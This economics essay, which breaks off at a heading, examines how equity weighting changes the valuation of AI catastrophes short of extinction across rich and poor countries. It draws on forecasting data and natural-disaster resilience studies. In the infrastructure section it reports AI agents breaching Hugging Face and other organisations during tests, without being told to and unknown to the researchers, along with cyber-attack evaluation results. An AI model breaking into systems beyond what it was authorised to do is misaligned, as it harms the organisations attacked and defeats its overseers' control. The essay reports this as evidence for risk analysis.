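# Equity weighting and AI catastrophes short of extinction: valuing unequal losses across countries

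## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Equity weighting is a way to add up gains and losses across people with different incomes. It counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one, because the poor person will miss it more. Economists know it mainly from work on climate change, where the people who burn the fuel and the people who suffer the damage often live in different countries. Advanced artificial intelligence could raise a similar problem. If an AI system failed or someone misused it, it might wreck economies, start wars or disable infrastructure around the world without killing everyone, and the losses could fall unevenly on rich and poor countries. Economists who study AI risk have mostly worked on human extinction.

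### One disaster in two countries

Suppose an AI-driven failure takes down payment systems and power grids, and repairs take a year. One person lives in a rich country and consumes $40,000 of goods and services a year. Another lives in a poor country and consumes $4,000. Both spend everything they earn, so income equals consumption, and a dollar buys the same things in either place. The rich country has backup generators and a government that can borrow, and the first person loses a tenth of a year's consumption. The poor country has fewer such protections, and the second person loses four tenths. These fractions are the countries' *damage shares* (d). They are hypothetical, and the example assumes that the poorer country loses the larger share.

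The richer person loses more money, $4,000 compared with $1,600. That leaves the richer person with about $99 a day instead of about $110, which might mean no holiday and another year with the old car. The poorer person is left with less than $7 a day instead of about $11, and has to cut back on meals and school fees. Most people would still say that the poorer person has had the worse year.

### What an extra dollar is worth

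Economists call well-being *utility* and the utility that one more dollar brings *marginal utility*. Marginal utility falls as income rises. As the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024), extra money is "really valuable when you're poor and less valuable when you're rich".

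The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how fast the value of a dollar falls as consumption rises. In the standard form, marginal utility is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption. At η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Halving income doubles the value of a dollar at η = 1 and quadruples it at η = 2. The poorer person in the example has a tenth of the richer one's income, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person at η = 1 and a hundred times as much at η = 2. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses γ instead of η, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses θ.

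The two-country example does not depend much on the exact value of η. The poorer person's $1,600 loss outweighs the richer person's $4,000 loss if a dollar is worth more than 2.5 times as much to the poorer person. With a tenfold income gap, that happens when η is above about 0.4. The true threshold is slightly lower because each additional dollar is harder to lose than the one before. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 in their own calculations, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable empirical estimates.

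η is used to measure two different things. In models of AI risk, it measures aversion to gambles, because a person for whom extra dollars quickly lose their value will not risk much to get more of them. In equity weighting, it determines how a dollar to one person is weighed against a dollar to another. The usual utility functions use the same value for both, though the two need not be equal. Growiec and Prettner similarly warn that a number describing how individuals like to spread consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

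### Adding up losses without weights

The conventional way to total the damage ignores all of this and simply adds the dollars. The two people together lose $5,600, of which $4,000 is lost in the rich country. If a government could afford to protect only one of them, and protection cost the same in both places, this method would favour the person on $40,000.

The usual defence is the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever pay. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, review the arguments for relying on hypothetical compensation. One is that taxes and transfers redistribute income better than regulations do, so regulators should maximise total net benefits and leave redistribution to the tax system. Another is that winners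 and losers will alternate over many policies, so no group does badly for long. Critics reply that redistribution has its own costs, and that a test based on willingness to pay always favours the rich because they can pay more. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues proposed in 1996 that analysts should ask whether compensation is likely, not just whether it is possible.

People can reasonably disagree about this defence within one country, but it looks much weaker across borders. No world tax authority exists, and Bressler and Heal point out that people in Niger receive nothing from the United States for deaths that American emissions will cause decades from now. Another problem is that economists often compare countries in dollars adjusted for local prices, as in the example above, but nobody can make a payment in adjusted dollars. Passing the test in those dollars therefore doesn't show that the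 winners could really pay.

Bressler and Heal wrote about greenhouse gases, but in a footnote they extend the point to safety rules for high-security biological laboratories, where a leak could start a pandemic abroad. An AI disaster is more like a lab leak than like climate change, because the probability is small, the harm is worldwide, and one country writes the rules. If a company in a rich country builds a dangerous AI system and the resulting crash empties shops in a poor one, the shoppers have no more claim on the company's profits than the people of Niger have on American drivers for the harm from their emissions.

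An analyst who adds up dollar losses without weighting them is making a value judgment about how much a poor person's hardship counts. Bressler and Heal show that the unweighted sum is equivalent to a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility (economists call these Negishi weights). These weights exactly cancel the extra value of a dollar to a poor person.

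### The equity weight

An *equity weight* is a factor that multiplies each person's gain or loss in money. It equals the ratio of the reference income to the person's own income, raised to the power η, so it rises as income falls. The *reference income* is the income at which the weight equals one. With a reference income of $40,000 and η = 1, the richer person's weight is 1 and the poorer person's is 10. The poorer person's loss of $1,600 counts as $16,000, four times the richer person's loss. A different reference income would change both weighted losses but not their four-to-one ratio.

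According to *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, income weights of this type raise the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide about eightfold.

The name "equity weight" is slightly misleading. A weight based on falling marginal utility only converts dollars into something closer to well-being, and doesn't express a preference for equality itself. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call these "utility-weights". Some economists keep the word "equity" for weights that add a moral judgement, such as that helping the worse-off matters more even when the gain in well-being is the same. Someone can accept the factor of ten without accepting that judgement.

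### Putting deaths and money on one scale

The year without power cost the two people money. A worse disaster would also kill people, and the loss from extinction is entirely loss of life, so comparing these outcomes requires an exchange rate between lives and consumption. Economists estimate that rate from how much money people accept to take small risks of death, or pay to avoid them. For example, they look at how much more a dangerous job pays than a safe one.

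The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the amount of money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. According to Bressler and Heal, Americans give up roughly $1,100 for a cut of 1 in 10,000. If ten thousand people each pay that, they spend about $11 million and can expect one fewer death, so the VSL is about $11 million. This does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum, or that a government thinks a life is worth that much.

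Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a statistical life at a round $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment protects all of the person's remaining years, perhaps forty, which makes the sum less strange than it looks. But the evidence for the $10 million figure concerns risks far smaller than 1%, and people's budgets limit what they can pay to avoid large risks.

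The VSL also rises with income, because richer people can afford to pay more for safety. If it rises in proportion, the person on $40,000 has ten times the VSL of the person on $4,000, and an unweighted sum values the richer person's death at ten times the poorer person's. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries at ten times deaths in developing ones, and India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory". Equity weights can remove this gap. When the VSL is proportional to income and η = 1, the poorer person's weight is ten times as large, which exactly offsets the lower VSL, so the two deaths count the same.

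For comparisons with lost consumption, a smaller unit is handier. The *value of a life-year* (v) is what a year of life is worth, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones gets it for the United States by spreading $10 million over the forty years that a 40-year-old might have left. That makes about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times consumption of $40,000, so v ≈ 6. In symbols:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

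The top of the fraction is the utility of a year alive, on a scale where death is zero. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts that to dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars to years of consumption. If every dollar added the same utility, v would be 1. It is higher because a person who dies loses all their consumption, including the first dollars, spent on food and shelter, which do far more good than the last ones.

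The 6 is a rough figure for the United States. Jones's 2025 paper uses American consumption of $56,000 a person, which with the same $250,000 gives a v of about 4.5. In Jones's model, v falls as consumption falls for any η of 1 or more, so the 6 needs adjusting before it can be used for a country where consumption is $4,000 a person.

### Extinction, and what falls short of it

*Extinction* means that every human being dies. A *sub-extinction catastrophe* is a disaster of global scale that leaves most of humanity alive. A disaster that killed most people but not everyone would fit neither definition. Growiec and Prettner follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining the better-known term "existential risk" as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also some catastrophes that people survive, such as one that leaves them under permanent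 AI control. A year without power, however bad, would normally not be an existential risk.

Extinction kills more people than a partial catastrophe, and it also prevents all future births. A partial catastrophe leaves survivors, who may or may not recover, and some of them will have lost much more than others. Equity weights matter most when comparing those survivors' losses.

Even when deaths are the only loss counted, economists disagree about whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. In his 2023 model, Jones treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. He notes that many people consider the extinction risk worse, and that their view could justify more caution. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers one reason to agree with them: people who care about their descendants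 can hedge against individual deaths by having children, but they cannot hedge against extinction this way.

### The two questions

The question is how much equity weights increase the welfare loss from a partial catastrophe relative to the loss from extinction. A convenient measure is the *extinction-equivalent* (R), the welfare loss from a catastrophe divided by the welfare loss from everyone's death. An R of 0.01 would mean that a hundred such catastrophes were as bad as one extinction. Equity weights raise the numerator when poor people bear heavy losses. They may also raise the denominator, depending on how one values the lives of the poor, so the answer isn't obvious from the two-country example.

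Does the change also lower the AI risk worth accepting for growth? Economists call the most risk worth accepting a *risk cutoff*, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which developing or using AI is still worthwhile in a model. Jones's 2023 growth model gives a cutoff for extinction. Counting partial catastrophes adds to the expected harm from AI and should lower the cutoff. But the weights also apply to gains. If AI made poor countries much richer, each extra dollar there would count for more too, and Jones expects people on low incomes to be more willing to accept the risks of AI in exchange for higher living standards.

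Most economic models of AI risk cannot be used to answer either question, because they contain one representative person and one disaster. In Jones's 2023 model, N identical people all live or all die. His 2025 model has a single representative agent facing a one-time risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner come a little closer, since they include permanent disempowerment among their disasters and write down a welfare function with a parameter for inequality aversion, but their calculations use humanity's total consumption, regardless of who gets it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds competing firms, but its disaster is still doom.

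Two papers are partial exceptions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies prioritarian weighting, which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse-off, but his question is when to build superintelligence. He finds that the weighting favours building it sooner. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a shock that need not kill anyone and that affects two groups, an ordinary household and the owners of private AI capital. Total consumption rises by half, but the household's share of it halves, which leaves the household 25% poorer. However, both groups live in one economy, total consumption grows, whereas it would shrink in a collapse, and the model's main purpose is to explain the price of AI stocks. The paper also calls for some care, because AI agents generated most of it and Chen says in the preface that one of its propositions is wrong as written.

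No published model appears to combine rich and poor countries, a partial catastrophe and a risk cutoff. The parts exist separately in research on growth and AI risk, welfare losses from catastrophes, and equity weighting in climate economics.

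## Which AI disasters would stop short of extinction, and how likely are they?

The two-country example began with an AI failure that knocked out power and payments for a year. AI could also cause an economic collapse or a war that did worldwide damage but left most people alive. These disasters overlap, since a long enough blackout would wreck an economy and a large war would cause both. Their losses differ, though, because a financial collapse mainly reduces consumption, while a nuclear war also kills people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover all of them. Its definition includes severe disruption to the global social and political order as well as several million deaths.

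### Infrastructure failure

Such a disaster could start with an attack or a mistake. Criminals might use AI to break into the computers that run a power grid. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) might break in without anyone asking it to. Or a utility might hand its controls to software that fails in unusual weather.

The first failure then has to spread, which it can do because many organisations rent the same cloud services and run the same programs, and because essential services depend on each other. Phone masts, card terminals and water pumps, for example, all stop without electricity. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex and tightly connected system combine in ways nobody foresaw. His example is a highly optimised global supply chain that a minor disruption could bring down.

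People would notice the outage within hours. Consumption would fall first, as shops stopped taking payments and deliveries failed to arrive. The number of deaths would depend on how long hospitals, water treatment and food supplies were disrupted. Engineers can often restore software from backups in days or weeks, but they have to wait for replacements when equipment is physically damaged. A year-long outage like the one in the example would probably require physical damage in many countries at once.

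Evidence that AI can carry out the break-in has grown quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) cited security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyber operations. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* (2026), the report still described fully autonomous attacks as limited. AI agents lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without human help.

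That judgement was soon out of date. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results from two simulated networks used to test how far a model can carry an attack. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the second test, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the target in the second test as an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

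AISI also tracks how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend.

The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI says its results do not show how the models would fare against real, defended systems. But the task-length figures come from tests with a tight limit on computing, so they understate what the models can do, and developers have released stronger models since.

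In summer 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations. OpenAI disclosed in late July that during a test, its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek news site insider.gr. METR, an independent research group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems.

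The reported damage reached a handful of organisations, far short of a global blackout. The incidents matter more as evidence about control, since nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. To cause a worldwide failure, attackers or agents would have to get into many well-defended operators in many countries and do damage that outlasted the backups. Neither the tests nor the incidents come close to showing damage that lasting.

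Reported cybercrime losses are also far below the scale of a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Even that is less than 0.1% of the world economy's annual output, which exceeds $100 trillion. Unreported losses would add to the total, but they would have to be enormous to change this conclusion.

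### Economic collapse

An economy could also collapse while its power grid still works. Suppose many banks and funds let AI systems trade and lend, and those systems learned from similar data. A shock that they all misread would make them sell the same assets at once. Falling prices would reduce the value of the collateral for other loans, so lenders would demand repayment and borrowers would have to sell more. If banks then stopped lending, ordinary firms could not pay wages or buy imports.

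Prices might fall in minutes, but the job losses would take months. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, automated selling helped push the main share indices down by about 5% within minutes. They rebounded almost as quickly, and the crash had little effect on the broader economy. To cause a collapse, a fall in prices would have to last long enough to make lenders fail.

AI could also cause a slower disaster through job losses. If it replaced a large share of workers within a few years, households would lose wages and governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help. Chin treats mass unemployment as a first effect that could lead to political instability and social breakdown, and he thinks the literature often neglects these second effects. But AI that replaces workers also produces goods and services, which makes some people richer. Total consumption could therefore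 rise while many households lost badly, as in Chen's model of an ordinary household and the owners of AI capital. Total consumption would fall only if something else also went wrong, such as a wave of defaults or a breakdown of trade.

Either way, people would mostly lose consumption, possibly for years. Some would die of hunger or untreated illness, especially where families have no savings and governments cannot borrow.

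The evidence here is thin. The most relevant source is a Delphi study from late 2025, in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the panel rated finance and insurance among the most exposed sectors, close behind information and national security. The experts pointed to fraud, security flaws and system failures, which are different from thousands of trading systems making the same mistake at once.

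The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even if society took cost-effective precautions. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of a year's world output. If everyone in the world lost a tenth of a year's consumption, as the richer person does in the example, the total loss would be several trillion dollars. An expert could therefore be nearly certain of a $100 billion loss and still think a loss of a tenth of everyone's consumption very unlikely.

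### War

The weapons for a war that kills hundreds of millions already exist, so AI would only have to help start it. Software that interprets radar and satellite data could report an attack that isn't happening, and commanders with minutes to decide could trust it and retaliate, provoking a real attack. A war could also start with every system working as designed. A government that expects AI to give a rival a decisive military lead might strike before that happens, and a government that already has the lead might start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

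A nuclear exchange could kill millions of people in a day. Survivors would then face years of lost production, trade and harvests, including in countries that took no part. A conventional war between large powers would do its damage more slowly, but it would also kill people and reduce consumption.

Most of the evidence is expert opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals, many of whom had worked in the American government. Of these, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Half were concerned about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and 21% felt positive about it. Wrong or ambiguous warnings of attack and the tendency to trust a machine when time is short ranked among the top dangers, at 62% each. In their written answers,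 respondents worried more about nuclear use through error than about a deliberate attack.

The institute recruited people with relevant experience, so the percentages come from a selected group. They also reflect what these people fear, unlike the cyber tests, which measured what AI systems did. It is hard to judge from either how close AI has brought the world to an accidental war.

### How likely is a catastrophe, compared with extinction?

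Comparing the two requires a separate forecast for each. The best source is still a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

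The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The last column of the table divides the first probability by the second.

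| By the year | Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 2030 | AI experts | 0.35% | 0.02% | about 18 |
| 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | about 24 |
| 2050 | AI experts | 5% | 1.1% | about 4.5 |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 5.6 |
| 2100 | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

In their forecasts for 2100, superforecasters and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but much less about the ratio of catastrophes with survivors to extinctions. The catastrophe figures include almost any extinction, because killing everyone also kills more than 10% of people. Subtracting extinctions leaves about 4.6 catastrophes with survivors for each extinction on the superforecasters' medians, and 3 on the experts'. These ratios are approximate because dividing or subtracting two medians need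 not reproduce any one person's view. Some of the catastrophes with survivors would still kill most of humanity, so they would fall outside the definition of a sub-extinction catastrophe.

Partial catastrophes deserve as much attention as extinction when their probability multiplied by their average welfare loss is as large as it is for extinction. If they are three to five times as likely as extinction, this happens when the average one is a third to a fifth as bad (a ratio R of about 0.33 to 0.2).

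Forecasters seem to think that an AI disaster this large is unusually likely to cause extinction. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction by 2100, a ratio of about 54. A war that AI merely helped to start might look more like the nuclear case than the AI one, with many more partial catastrophes for each extinction. The AI ratio of 4 to 6 therefore shouldn't be applied to every kind of AI disaster.

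### How much weight the ratio can bear

Small changes in the extinction forecasts change the ratio a lot, and those forecasts are the least reliable numbers in the table. Hadshar also reports the answers of the superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts. Their medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 21. Their catastrophe forecast was only slightly lower than that of other superforecasters, but their extinction forecast was much lower. Nobody yet knows whether people who are better at predicting others' answers are also more accurate over such long periods.

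The wording of a question can matter even more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the general public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it was smaller among tournament participants. If people do struggle with very small probabilities, the extinction forecasts will have larger errors than the catastrophe forecasts, which will make the ratio between them inaccurate too.

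Another worry is that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

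*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) raises the more basic objection that no validated model or method supports any of these extinction estimates. The essay does not reject forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the institute's expert panel. If the objection is right, the ratio divides a rough number by something close to a guess. It would still be reasonable to think partial catastrophes are more likely than extinction, but not to treat "four times" as a measurement.

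### What the 2026 forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel about AI catastrophes in May and June 2026, using the same 10% threshold. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts surveyed in 2022 said 5% by 2050, but they were a different panel, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The published highlights include no forecast of extinction, so the ratio cannot be updated.

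The panel's median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction from about 0.2% to 1% when told to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. Both increases are roughly four- or fivefold, so they give no reason to expect faster progress to change the ratio between the two risks much, though the people and the assumptions differ.

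AI models now make such forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several models research the questions and submit new probabilities every week. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%, which is compatible with the experts' 2%. Harford sees more promise in the project's questions about smaller losses, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can check those forecasts and may learn from them about the larger risks.

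### Disasters that a count of deaths leaves out

The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel both defined a catastrophe by deaths alone. If AI took down payments and power worldwide for a year, halved the incomes of a billion people and killed 1% of humanity (some 80 million people), that would not count as a catastrophe. A purely economic collapse would not count either. The true ratio of partial catastrophes to extinctions must therefore be higher than the tournament suggests, perhaps much higher, although the disasters left out would be less severe on average.

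Forecasts with lower thresholds only partly fill the gap. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. By the experts' estimates, such an event is about thirty times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity. But a train crash caused by AI could meet the lower threshold if it killed 50 people, and a very wide range of disasters lies between the two thresholds.

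The Institute for Security and Technology asked about a point in that range, an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. Forty percent of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, so the median answer was below 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* comes closer to measuring other kinds of harm. The institute brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, and asked them how likely severe effects were over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned, a narrower gap than the roughly 20 percentage points between them on existential catastrophe by 2100. However, the question also includes extinction, and a thousand years is far too long a period for a decision about AI policy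 today.

None of these forecasts gives the chance of an AI disaster that destroys, say, a fifth of the world's consumption but kills few people. An analyst who wants to include such a disaster has to assume its probability.

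## Would poorer countries lose more?

The two-country example assumes that the poorer country loses 40% of its consumption and the richer one 10%, which could be wrong. An AI disaster that disabled computers might do the most harm in the countries that depend most on them. No such disaster has happened, so the evidence has to come from floods, earthquakes, a pandemic and a banking crisis, and it is mixed.

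### Exposure, sensitivity and recovery

A country's damage share depends on its *exposure* (how much it relies on whatever fails), its *sensitivity* (how much it loses when that fails) and its *ability to recover*. Income affects each differently.

Exposure to a digital failure mostly rises with income. Few Swedes carry cash, and a week without card payments would stop much of their shopping. A farming family in Malawi that sells maize for banknotes and has no electricity at home would be affected much less. Kenya is one exception, since many people there pay for everyday goods by phone. Exposure to natural hazards depends far less on income. According to the World Bank's *Rethinking Resilience*, natural disasters since 1960 have struck high-income countries at roughly the same rate as poorer ones.

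Poorer countries can be more or less sensitive than rich ones to the same disruption. Rich countries have sturdier buildings and better-equipped hospitals, but their supermarkets keep little stock and rely on computer-scheduled deliveries. Many businesses in Lagos already own generators because the grid fails so often. But a family that spends most of its income on food has little else to cut.

Money helps most consistently with recovery. A rich country can usually borrow cheaply in an emergency, and its residents are more likely to have savings, insurance and unemployment benefits.

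Which country loses more can therefore change over time. In a failure that lasts a few days, the richer country might lose the larger share of its consumption because it depended more on what broke. Over several years, the poorer country might lose more because it recovers more slowly.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

The main evidence for larger losses among the poor comes from World Bank research on natural disasters. *Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017) estimated people's average annual losses from floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries.

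They took the expected damage to buildings and other assets from a United Nations catastrophe model. They divided each country's damage between the poorest fifth of the population and everyone else, using data on where people live and how solid their homes are. Then they worked out the lost income. A herder who loses a third of the herd loses about a third of the income it brings, while a pension from the national budget hardly changes. Savings, insurance, money from relatives and government aid replace some of the lost income, and the rest becomes lost consumption.

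The last step converts lost consumption into lost well-being. The researchers set η at 1.5, so a dollar is worth about 2.8 times as much to someone with half the income. They express the result as the fall in national consumption that would do the same total harm if the whole population shared it perfectly.

The 2005 Mumbai floods destroyed assets worth 35 billion rupees, which caused people to lose about 39 billion rupees of consumption. Poor households were 71% more likely than average to have water in their homes, and they lost about 60% more relative to their wealth. When the researchers accounted for who bore the losses, the harm rose to the equivalent of a perfectly shared loss of about 60 billion rupees. The affected poor lost about 11% of their consumption and the other affected households about 8%, a much smaller gap than in the two-country example.

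Across the 117 countries, natural disasters destroy assets worth $327 billion a year. Hallegatte and colleagues put the well-being loss at about $520 billion, or 60% more. The poorest fifth of people bear 11% of the asset losses and 47% of the well-being losses.

They call the ratio of asset losses to well-being losses *socio-economic resilience*, the ability to suffer damage to assets without an equal fall in well-being. It averages 63% and ranges from 25% in Guatemala to 81% in Denmark. A dollar of damage does as much harm as a perfectly shared loss of about $1.25 in Denmark and $4 in Guatemala.

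*Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise for 132 countries with a more detailed model. It divides each population into five income groups instead of two, and assumes each household rebuilds at the pace that minimizes its loss of well-being, given its savings. Rebuilding faster leaves less money for food and rent now but shortens the time a household lives on a reduced income. On average, a dollar of damage reduces well-being as much as a uniform $2 fall in consumption. Low-income countries lose 67% more well-being per dollar of damage than high-income countries and take 56% longer to recover.

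Middelanis and colleagues also publish their results country by country. The table gives averages of those results, counting each country equally regardless of population.

| Income group | Countries | Asset loss per year (% of GDP) | Well-being loss per year (% of GDP) | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Lower-middle | 42 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 40% |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 49% |
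| High | 39 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 60% |

Low-income and high-income countries lose almost the same share of GDP in physical damage. Lower-middle-income countries lose the most, partly because the group includes Haiti and Tajikistan, which each lose more than 2% a year. Resilience rises with each income group. In these results, the poorest countries are at a disadvantage almost entirely because of what happens after the damage.

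Income itself has little direct effect on resilience. Middelanis and colleagues find that a 10% rise in GDP per person goes with a gain of 0.9 percentage points in resilience, through more formal jobs, wider access to banking and broader social protection. A poor country with good social protection could therefore do better than its income suggests. But a programme that exists on paper may not reach the poorest people. Hallegatte and colleagues cite evidence that after floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6% of the very poor sought government help, compared with almost 90% of the well-off.

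### How large a gap does this support?

For the two countries in the example, the line that Middelanis and colleagues fit through their country results gives a resilience of about 36% at $4,000 a person and about 56% at $40,000. If both countries lost the same share of their assets, the poorer one's well-being loss would be about one and a half times as large relative to the size of its economy. Physical damage also tends to be slightly larger in poorer countries, though the tendency is too weak to distinguish from chance. With both effects included, the estimated well-being loss is about 1% of GDP a year in the poorer country and 0.5% in the richer one.

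The evidence from natural disasters thus supports a gap of about two to one, but the example assumes four to one. Even the two-to-one figure is rough, because income explains only about 8% of the variation between countries in yearly well-being losses. A country's exposure to earthquakes or cyclones matters much more.

Part of the gap also comes from inequality within poor countries rather than a larger damage share. Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe (2026), in *Coverage or Intensity of Support*, add more frequent disasters to the model and estimate yearly losses of $589 billion in assets, $758 billion in consumption and $1,143 billion in well-being. The damage share counts only the lost consumption. The well-being figure is higher because it reflects who loses that consumption, so it already includes equity weighting between people in the same country. An analyst who used it as a damage share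 and then gave extra weight to the country's poor households would count the same hardship twice.

None of these figures includes a weight between countries. In the 2017 results, Senegal and Germany had the same resilience, so $100 of damage in either country was equivalent to losing about $130 of national consumption. As Hallegatte and colleagues point out, that is more than 40 days of average income in Senegal and just over one day in Germany.

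The estimates for single countries are unreliable. Senegal's resilience is 76% in the 2017 study and 27% in the 2025 one. Guatemala's rose from 25% to 42%, and Tajikistan's comes out at 77%, just above Norway's. Changes in the model and the data are a likelier explanation for Senegal's drop than a collapse in its ability to cope over eight years. Still, resilience rises with income in both studies, so the general pattern doesn't depend on any one country.

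Both studies probably understate how much worse poor countries fare, because they count no deaths. Hallegatte and colleagues report that low-income countries had 9% of recorded disasters between 1980 and 2011 but 48% of the deaths. *Rethinking Resilience* says that a disaster can kill six times as many people in poorer countries. The 2017 study also leaves out droughts, rising food prices and political breakdown, any of which could follow a long failure of power and payment systems.

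### When nobody is outside the disaster

After a flood, help comes from people the flood missed, and the World Bank models rely on this. A pension, for example, hardly changes after a local disaster because the rest of the country keeps paying taxes. Hallegatte and colleagues note that this protection weakens when the whole country suffers, as when Hurricane Ivan cost Grenada 200% of its GDP in 2004. Grenada could still ask for help from abroad, but in a worldwide AI disaster, donors, lenders and the relatives who normally send money home would have losses of their own.

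That would be especially hard on the very poor, because even small amounts of help make a large difference to them. In simulations by Middelanis and colleagues, each dollar of cash support that reaches the poorest fifth after a disaster avoids $14 to $18 of well-being losses, before administrative costs. But rich countries rely on transfers too. According to the 2017 study, the poorest fifth of Danes receive 68% of their income from social protection, which the government pays through computers and banks. If an AI failure took down those systems, Denmark could lose much of the resilience it shows after a storm.

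Storms and earthquakes are therefore an imperfect guide to a global disaster. The pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis are better guides because they hit many countries at once.

### The pandemic

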